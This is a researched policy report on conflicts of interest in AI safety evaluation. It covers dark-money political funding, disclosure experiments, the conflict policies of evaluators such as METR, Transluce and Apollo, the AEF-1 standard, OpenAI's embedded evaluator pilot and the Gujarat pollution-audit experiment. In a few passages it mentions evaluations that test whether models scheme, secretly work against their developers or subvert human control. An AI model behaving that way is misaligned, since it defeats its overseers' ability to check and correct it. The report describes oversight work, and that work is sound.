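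Two former members of Congress set up Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group tied to three super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Federal election law does not require the group to name its donors, and Anthropic was the only one it had disclosed by April 2026, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported.

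Anthropic gave its $40 million in two equal gifts. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first in February, it did not mention elections. When it announced the second in July, it said neither gift could be used to influence elections.

That restriction made it possible to estimate how much election money came from unnamed donors. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. None of it could have come from Anthropic, so it must have come from people or organisations the group had not named. Transformer called the group a "dark money" vehicle, the usual American term for groups that spend on elections without disclosing their donors. Transformer found this ironic because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue.

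Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, where his name is public. He said the group's use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

Cohen is right that the practice is common. But Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors, as Transformer pointed out, even though the network also funds an advocacy group that does not. Transformer also conceded that secrecy about campaign money and secrecy about a dangerous AI model are different problems. (This is also a case of a publication criticizing allies of its main funder, Coefficient Giving.)

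By September 30, the sum had more than quadrupled from the April figure. The table combines the *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First* pages of Transformer's election tracker.

| Super PAC | From Public First Action, to September 30 | From listed individuals, to September 30 | Spent on races by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy (mostly backs Democrats) | $15.4 million | $0.2 million | $18.5 million |
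| Defending Our Values (mostly backs Republicans) | $7.9 million | $0.2 million | $7.9 million |
| Public First (passes money to the other two) | $1.0 million | $3.9 million | Nothing |
| Total | $24.3 million | $4.3 million | $26.4 million |

Excluding transfers among themselves, the three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million, 82% of it from Public First Action. Listed individuals gave $4.3 million, of which about $3.4 million came from Anthropic's staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Anthropic's corporate gifts could not go to elections, but its employees could spend their own money on them, and their donations are public.

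More than half of the network's election spending went to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million on him. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores finished second in the June primary.

The ban on using the money for elections also has less effect than it appears to. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $10 million for education only, the group can move all of the other donors' money to elections. The group would still comply with the restriction, but its election budget would double to $20 million. No public evidence shows that Public First Action did this, but outsiders could not tell without seeing its budget.

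They also cannot tell who the other donors are. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The donors of most of the remaining $60 million or so have not been publicly named. They could be Anthropic shareholders, people with no stake in any AI company, or both, and the conflict of interest would be very different in each case. Donors can have good reasons to want privacy, such as fear of their employer, though two people who gave openly to the Public First super PAC work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

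Voters can also learn a donor's name only after an election. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The fund spent the same amount helping Manny Rutinel, a Colorado candidate for Congress, who won the primary before the fund had to report where the money came from. The advertisements Transformer found were about immigration, prescription drug costs and voting rights. The arrangement was legal. Public First Action confirmed the payment and said the fund had chosen its own advertisements.

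Even the ordinary reports leave a gap in the record of donations. On December 1, four weeks after the general election, the tracker's pages for the two super PACs that spent the money were up to date on spending but showed donations only through September 30.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger disclosure rules that would make such money easier to follow. The group, which campaigns for tighter election law, does not think transparency would be enough and also wants to end the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit.

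### Donor lists and conflict statements

Watchdogs can publish much more than the law requires, and many do. Most often, they list their funders on a website, as METR and the Youth AI Safety Institute do, though neither gives amounts. A watchdog that worries about donors' privacy could give a range for each donor, such as "10% to 25% of last year's income".

Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund publish databases of their grants, usually with amounts and dates. The databases help most with small groups that publish nothing themselves. But funders choose what to include, and Tallinn's fund leaves out about half of his giving.

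Unlike both kinds of list, which describe an organisation, a conflict statement describes the people behind one piece of work. Medicine has the most developed conflict statements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks each author to disclose all support for the work itself, however old, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months. Its form covers grants, consulting fees, shares, unpaid leadership roles, and gifts of equipment or services. An AI evaluator who filled it in would have to report free tokens as well as cash. A friendship with someone at the company would probably go unreported unless the evaluator volunteered it in the final catch-all question.

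### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI evaluations. An audit card would state who ran the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It could be a section of an existing report, and the evaluator could redact confidential details.

Researchers read 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, to see how much evaluators already disclose. They scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine items. The average score was 0.86. Integrity, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid, scored lowest at 0.15. Only three reports gave any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly described the people hired to take the tests for comparison with the AI.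 Seven reports described the evaluators' resources or access.

All three METR reports in the sample scored zero on integrity, although METR's own guidance at the time recommended this disclosure. The figures are harder to interpret because more than half of the reports came from companies testing their own models. Their conflict of interest is obvious, so omitting a statement about it matters less than it would in a report presented as independent. The scores also measure only disclosure, so an excellent evaluation could score badly.

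Disclosure has since improved in at least some cases. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed the terms of the work and a team member's conflict of interest, and the AEF-1 standard now calls for such disclosures.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledged that small evaluators may not have time to prepare audit cards, and that readers would still struggle to verify them. An evaluator can easily leave out an awkward friendship with little chance of anyone finding out.

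### Does disclosure make advice less biased?

Disclosure is supposed to let readers allow for a possible bias and to encourage advisers to behave better because they know readers are watching. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both ideas in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and neither worked as hoped.

They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers. They could examine the jars closely, and each sent an estimator a written suggestion. The advisers fell into three groups:

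- Advisers without a conflict earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Their average suggestion was $16.48.
- Advisers with a hidden conflict earned more when the estimator guessed too high. They suggested $20.16 on average.
- Advisers with a disclosed conflict had the same incentive, but the estimators knew about it. They suggested $24.16.

The hidden conflict therefore added $3.68 to the average suggestion, and the disclosed one added $7.68, about twice as much. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators earned less, and advisers earned more, when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden.

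Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also ease an adviser's conscience, since the other person has had fair warning.

An AI evaluator has more reason than the student advisers to avoid exaggerating. It publishes under its own name, wants people to trust its next report, and has rivals and critics who may catch an exaggeration, while the students had little reputation to protect. But any bias in an evaluator's report is harder to correct for. A jar of coins has a correct value, and an estimator can tell which way the adviser wants to push the estimate. Someone who learns that METR uses free tokens from Anthropic can't tell whether to change METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up to 1.8 or 2.2, or leave it alone, and the two charges about Anthropic's influence imply biases in opposite directions.

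Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in the funding they disclosed. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had. They discounted company-funded trials even when the trials were rigorous. An honest evaluator that discloses a tie may therefore lose as much trust as a biased one, which gives it a reason to disclose as little as it can.

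Experts who see a disclosure may also ignore it. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at an emergency medicine journal in which some reviewers received the authors' conflict statements with the manuscript and others did not. The statements did not detectably change the reviewers' ratings, even for papers whose authors had reported conflicts.

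### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, and so gave better advice. The advisers in Cain and colleagues' experiment had no such choice.

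Watchdogs can often choose whether to accept a gift. A director who has to publish every gift may decide that a small one from an Anthropic executive is not worth having to explain. A group that needs the money to survive has less choice, so disclosure will do little to change its behaviour. This suggests that disclosure rules will reduce minor ties that a watchdog could easily give up more than they reduce dependence on a funder as large as Coefficient Giving.

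How people learn of a conflict also matters. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Most readers of a safety report already have that freedom, but a legislator who meets an evaluator in person does not. A committee's staff could therefore look up the evaluator's funding and brief members before the meeting.

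Disclosure can also let researchers make before-and-after comparisons across many grants, a use these experiments did not test. METR's list of names would not be enough, because researchers would need to know when each grant began, when it came up for renewal, and how much of the budget it covered.

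## Rules meant to keep funders and companies out of the findings

Disclosure makes a conflict of interest visible to readers but doesn't remove it. A firewall bars payments, people or decisions that could let the conflict affect the findings. Several AI evaluators publish such rules, and the AI Evaluator Forum has written a common standard. The rules work best against direct payments from a company to its evaluator, and much less well against the influence of friendships, donors' shareholdings and an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

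### What different firewalls block

The simplest rule is to refuse money from certain sources. METR takes no money from frontier AI companies or their employees, so it cannot lose a company grant over a harsh report. But the companies still control what METR can access, and foundations can favour evaluators whose views they like.

A funding cap limits how much of an organisation's income may come from one source, so that it could survive losing any single donor. METR once kept gifts from company employees below half of its funding. Big River Magazine's *Donor Transparency Policy* limits anonymous gifts to 15% of the nonprofit magazine's annual revenue.

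A cap on each donor's share of an evaluator's income fails when many donors have the same interest. If ten Anthropic employees each gave 8% of the income, none of them would break a 10% cap, but 80% of the income would come from people at one company. A better cap would apply to the combined donations of everyone whose wealth depends on the same company, though the evaluator would then have to find out what its donors own.

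Recusal works only when someone without the conflict can do the job. If a company might deny an evaluator further access after a bad report, everyone on the evaluator's staff has the same reason to be careful about criticising it, so recusing one person doesn't help.

Divestment (selling shares or giving them away) removes the owner's motive to protect the share price. An evaluator can divest and ask its staff to do the same, but it can't make its donors divest.

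Editorial control stops a funder or company from rewriting a report. Retraction Watch, a nonprofit that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, has a strict rule. Its policy, *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, gives funders no right to review what it publishes. An evaluator inside an AI company can hardly promise the same, because the company will want to check the report for trade secrets the evaluator has seen. Editorial control also doesn't stop an evaluator from leaving things out of its own first draft.

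A ban on pay that depends on findings stops a company from offering a bonus for a favorable report. The company can still rehire whichever evaluator was most agreeable last time, without writing that preference into a contract.

### Three evaluators' policies

METR, Transluce and Apollo Research all evaluate frontier AI companies but have made different choices about money. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Apollo tests whether models secretly work against their developers.

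Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows money from AI companies and their employees. In 2025 Transluce got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees, 6% from OpenAI employees, and nothing from the companies themselves. The employees' donations were all unrestricted, and METR would have declined them.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that AI evaluation should be modeled on larger, well-established industries, and that companies should pay evaluators a fair market price for their work until a better arrangement exists.

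| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company money | Refuses it | May accept it, including fees for evaluations | Generally asks for market-rate fees, but refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
| Gifts from company employees | Refuses them from frontier AI companies | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue | Not mentioned in its published norms |
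| Free tokens or computing | Uses them and discloses this | May accept them and discloses them in the research that uses them | Not mentioned in its published norms |
| Staff with a financial interest in the company | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses them if the interest is significant, counting a spouse's, partner's or dependent's holdings | Recuses them |
| Donors' AI shares | Names many donors, but not their holdings | Publishes the share of revenue from employees, but not what other donors own | Not mentioned in its published norms |

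METR's list names donors without giving amounts, while Transluce gives percentages without donors' names. Transluce's readers can see what share of its funding came from Anthropic's staff, but not whether one person or fifty people gave it. Losing one donor would badly hurt Transluce if that person gave the whole share, but would barely affect it if fifty people contributed.

Transluce's policy counts the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer because largely the same people govern it and OpenAI, so Transluce could not describe a grant from the foundation as ordinary philanthropy. Transluce also requires a company that pays for an evaluation to disclose the payment when it uses the results to satisfy a regulator or reassure the public. By November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

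Transluce's definition of a company employee leaves a gap because it covers only donors who worked at the company when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in March and donated the proceeds of Anthropic shares in April would not count, although their wealth might depend on Anthropic as much as before. Transluce also refuses any grant that would forbid it to study a subject. That prevents an outright ban, but a funder can still influence the agenda by paying only for the subjects it likes.

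METR relies more on judgment. It asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less, a test Bak-Coleman applied in his first article on the forum. The test could cover an old friendship, a job interview or a donor's shares, which a list of forbidden payments would not include. But METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think, and they know and like the people involved. Transluce's rule on significant financial interests is narrower but easier for others to check. An evaluator could sensibly use both, with automatic recusal for shares and a general test for everything else.

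Because the company pays Apollo, Apollo has a reason to keep it happy. That tie is easy to see, though, while an evaluator that works for free must get its money from someone else, whose interests may be harder to trace.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, on December 4, 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes Transluce as the forum's founder and chair. The standard ends with a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

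Five of its provisions directly concern conflicts of interest. Transluce's policy describes the one on conflict policies, and Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, has quoted or described the other four.

- **Control (2.2).** The company whose system is under evaluation must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflict policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy for its independent evaluations.
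- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation.
- **Ownership (2.4, item 3).** If a competitor of the company under evaluation owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose this.
- **Employment (2.4, item 5).** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

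Only the control provision prohibits any arrangement. The others require written statements, so an evaluator with a fairly serious conflict can comply by disclosing it. "Financial control" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic probably does not gain financial control over METR by giving it free tokens, since METR's donors would still pay its staff if the tokens stopped. A fee that covered 60% of an evaluator's budget would be much harder to judge.

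Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, and some possible rules would have cost them a lot of money. A ban on gifts from company employees would have cut Transluce's 2025 revenue by 38%. This is a reason to want people outside the forum to review the standard, as Bak-Coleman has done, but it does not show that Transluce's funding influenced the standard.

METR used the standard's checklist in the May 2026 report on its pilot with four companies, and Transluce used it for a study of how chatbots handle mental health.

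### The September 2026 letter

Within a few days of each other in September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum followed on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI. The heads of Transluce, SaferAI and AVERI also signed, and their organisations could gain work if companies followed the letter's recommendations.

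The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
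3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should also have funding that they can count on after a harsh report.
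5. Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

These conditions go well beyond the five AEF-1 provisions. The ownership rule forbids what evaluators need only disclose under AEF-1, and the retaliation rule covers pressure that involves no payment. But AEF-1 describes how an evaluator should run an evaluation, while much of what the letter calls for depends on what the companies do.

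### OpenAI's first embedded evaluators

An early test came two months later, on November 16, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models.

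| What the letter's signatories want | What Transluce has at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Editorial control and no pay tied to findings | Editorial control and no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff |
| Several evaluators | OpenAI chose four |
| Few redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Public findings and evidence | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
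| Direct contact with the board | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report, and Transluce can take concerns to it |
| Protection from retaliation | Not mentioned in Transluce's published terms |
| Access like a senior employee's | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on any requests for more |

Transluce wrote that this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It has promised to report which requests OpenAI approved and declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

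The ban on publishing results about internal models may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will see at least one model that the public cannot use. If its most worrying finding concerned that model, only OpenAI and the foundation's committee would read about it. Transluce could still truthfully say that it had editorial control over its public report.

OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff lets it screen them for conflicts of interest, which might exclude somebody with a large holding in Anthropic. OpenAI could also use that power to keep out a researcher who was likely to be harsh. There is no sign that it has done so, but if it cited a conflict of interest, outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

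Apollo's arrangement is longer, with six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. It may publish information learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

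These rules let Apollo show that something is missing, but they may also discourage employees who want to report a problem quietly. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also has a tie to OpenAI that rules about money would not cover. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint research in which Apollo and OpenAI tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training gives models a reason to subvert human control. It may therefore judge methods it has already worked on with OpenAI, and it could be reluctant to find a flaw it missed the first time. But its earlier work should also help it know where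 to look for flaws.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages to see what employees tell one another. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

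OpenAI also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It is true that no regulator or industry body has made any standards binding. But the forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted them or explained which ones it thought unreasonable.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators and was glad the company had done this voluntarily, but he thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In its part of the programme, METR will set its own priorities, within the agreed access, as it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed.

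### Recent jobs and pending offers

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for conflicts of interest that AEF-1 would miss. He complained that the standard ignores the large literature on them and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. By comparison, the medical journal editors' policy is about a page long.

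He illustrated the problem with two invented siblings, Ann and Andy, who start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his shares to Ann and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace the ones he gave up. Andy also worries that the company will not invite him back after a bad report. He writes a favorable report and takes the job.

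Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this. He writes "specific" because the general disclosure clause would presumably require an honest Andy to mention all of it. The specific questions matter most when people are less honest or sincerely don't think a tie is relevant.

His first objection is that the employment question covers only whether staff work for the company while they are evaluating it. Someone who left the company last month, or plans to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The medical journal editors' form also covers the past three years, and *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, asks about the past four.

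Bak-Coleman gave three examples:

- METR answered "No" on simultaneous employment in its November assessment of Anthropic, although a team member had been in job talks with the company.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. His old job does not appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

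None of these examples shows that anyone's judgment was biased. METR correctly answered "No" to the question but disclosed the job talks anyway, which suggests that it took the general duty to disclose seriously. This also supports Bak-Coleman's criticism of the question, since a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer and left the talks out.

The forum could easily fix this by asking about jobs, consulting and offers in the past three years, and about any talks under way. The answers might get long because many people in the field have worked for AI companies, but an evaluator could give them in a short table.

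A cooling-off period would make people wait (for example, a year) before going to work for a company they had just assessed. Disclosure alone would not prevent such a move. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the protocols for its embedded evaluators. Cooling-off periods might deter some researchers from joining an evaluation organization, because they could not work at a leading company soon afterwards.

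### Goodfire and control by a competitor

AEF-1's control clause covers only the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman pointed out that OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaking the clause. The evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shares, but could still carry out the evaluation.

Goodfire is a real but weaker example of this. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman noted that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

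Anthropic's stake in the evaluator Goodfire gives Goodfire little financial reason, by itself, to be hard on OpenAI. Goodfire does not automatically gain when Anthropic does well, and Anthropic would even gain slightly if OpenAI became a good customer of Goodfire. Good Ventures, by contrast, may own part of Anthropic, so its budget could rise with Anthropic's shares.

Influence and access to information are more plausible worries. Some investors get a board seat, a say in major decisions or regular reports on the business. Goodfire's researchers will examine the inner workings of models from OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. OpenAI presumably considered this before giving them access, and it has strong reasons to protect its secrets. The public can't protect itself in the same way, because it doesn't know what rights Anthropic has as an investor.

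Mowshowitz relayed a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has far more at stake than one employee with a job offer. Turning down the offer would reduce the conflict, but OpenAI could make another. AEF-1's employment question wouldn't cover this either, because a takeover offer isn't a job.

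How much this matters depends on what Goodfire's work is for. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience and expects them to use the findings to make its models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work and was happy for OpenAI to get the help. A company can reasonably hire a consultant that its rival has invested in, but it would be a problem if OpenAI presented the consultant's work as independent scrutiny. OpenAI did announce Goodfire alongside three groups whose work is closer to independent scrutiny.

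The stricter rule that Bak-Coleman prefers comes from cardiology. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology publish guidelines on which treatments doctors should use. The two groups treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. The member can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

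Claude and ChatGPT compete, so Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would count under this rule. A cardiology panel can leave the vote to its other members, but Goodfire's tie applies to the whole company. The closest equivalent would be for Goodfire to run its tests and for another evaluator, without the tie, to decide what they show about OpenAI's safety.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter comes closer to the cardiology rule than AEF-1 does, because it objects to ownership by frontier AI companies in general, but it doesn't define ownership. Goodfire fails for as long as Anthropic keeps its stake if any shareholding counts, but may pass if only a controlling stake does. The forum could resolve this by setting a percentage and requiring evaluators to disclose any special rights that come with the shares.

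### Relatives, friends and the next invitation

Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his story, Andy's shares go to his sister, and no specific question covers a sister.

Transluce's policy has a similar gap. It automatically recuses people whose spouse, partner or dependent has a significant financial interest in the company. A sister's shares would not trigger automatic recusal, and neither would a spouse's unpaid seat on the company's board. Staff must report potential conflicts of any kind, so Transluce could still act on these, but it would have to decide case by case.

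The medical journals' form would usually miss friendships too. Asking evaluators to disclose every friendship would be intrusive, and in a field this small the list might be too long to be useful. A narrower question might work better, such as whether anyone on the team is related to, lives with or is dating somebody who worked on the system under evaluation. An evaluator could answer without naming anyone, for example by writing that one of its eight team members has such a tie and did not work on the conclusions.

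Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' interest in future access. This is probably his strongest point, because the pressure exists even if the company does and says nothing. An evaluator with no company money, no shares and full editorial control could still want the company to grant it access again next year.

Transluce's six-week pilot will end around mid-January 2027 if it starts on time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not agreed on the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the next assessment.

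The letter's condition on retaliation gives evaluators partial protection. A company can promise not to sue an evaluator, and donors can promise to keep funding it. It is much harder to prove that a company stopped inviting an evaluator back because of what the evaluator wrote, since the company could always say that it wanted different expertise. One remedy would be for the two to agree on the next assessment, including the evaluator's access, before the evaluator submits its first report. Transluce has promised to publish the requests that OpenAI declines. If it does, outsiders could also see whether Transluce's access shrinks after it criticizes OpenAI.

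### Donors with shares in the company

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his story, the father invests in the company and funds the evaluator through his charity.

The provisions on control and ownership do not cover this case, because they deal with companies that control or own part of the evaluator. The father's charity is neither an AI company nor a shareholder in the evaluator. The general disclosure clause might apply, but only if the evaluator considers a donor's investments relevant, and Andy might sincerely think his father's shares had nothing to do with his work.

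Transluce goes further. When it publishes findings about a company, it will disclose whether it has received money from employees of that company or its immediate competitors. Its report on OpenAI should mention the gifts from Anthropic's staff, which were about five times as large as those from OpenAI's staff. But the rule depends on where donors work, not what they own, so it would cover a junior Anthropic employee with $50,000 in shares but not an outside investor with $500 million in shares.

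Evaluators often can't know what their donors own, particularly when the money comes through a pooled fund, so it is reasonable not to demand a complete list. An evaluator could still ask any donor who provides more than 5% of its budget whether shares in a frontier AI company make up a large part of the donor's wealth, then publish the answer or the refusal to answer.

Medicine is a less useful model for this rule because the funder with the conflict is usually the drug company, which authors already have to name. Philanthropists who own shares in the companies their grantees assess are a less familiar problem in medicine, so the forum would have to write much of the rule itself.

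## Funding models in which the company does not choose its watchdog

Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce can work inside OpenAI because OpenAI picked them. An evaluator that hopes a company will pick it again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed or it works for free.

The company is an obvious candidate to pay for evaluations because it has the money and creates the risk. But when the company also picks the evaluator and can replace it, evaluators compete partly on leniency. Credit ratings have the same problem. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies had more business to lose.

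Other funding models separate these powers differently. The important differences are in who pays in, who allocates the money and who can dismiss the evaluator.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The system already had safeguards like those people now propose for AI. Auditors had to meet technical standards, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

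It still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that fell under this part of the audit rule. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed in the old system, while the researchers randomly put the other 233 into a new one with four changes:

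- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a central pool of money they had raised for the study. This covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which readings the colleges would check.
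- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges' readings at some plants in the old system also showed how much its auditors were misreporting. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, with most readings just below it. The colleges found 59% of the readings above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in the old system falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

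Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The fall was clear for water pollution but could have been chance for air pollution. The size of the average fall also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

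The researchers could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing.

In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. The experiment paid auditors with research money, so it did not test having the plants pay. But the statewide design shows that a company can pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

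### What an AI scheme could copy

A fixed fee would be easy to copy. An administrator could set a price for each kind of assessment that is high enough to pay for careful work, and could stop companies from looking for the cheapest or friendliest evaluator.

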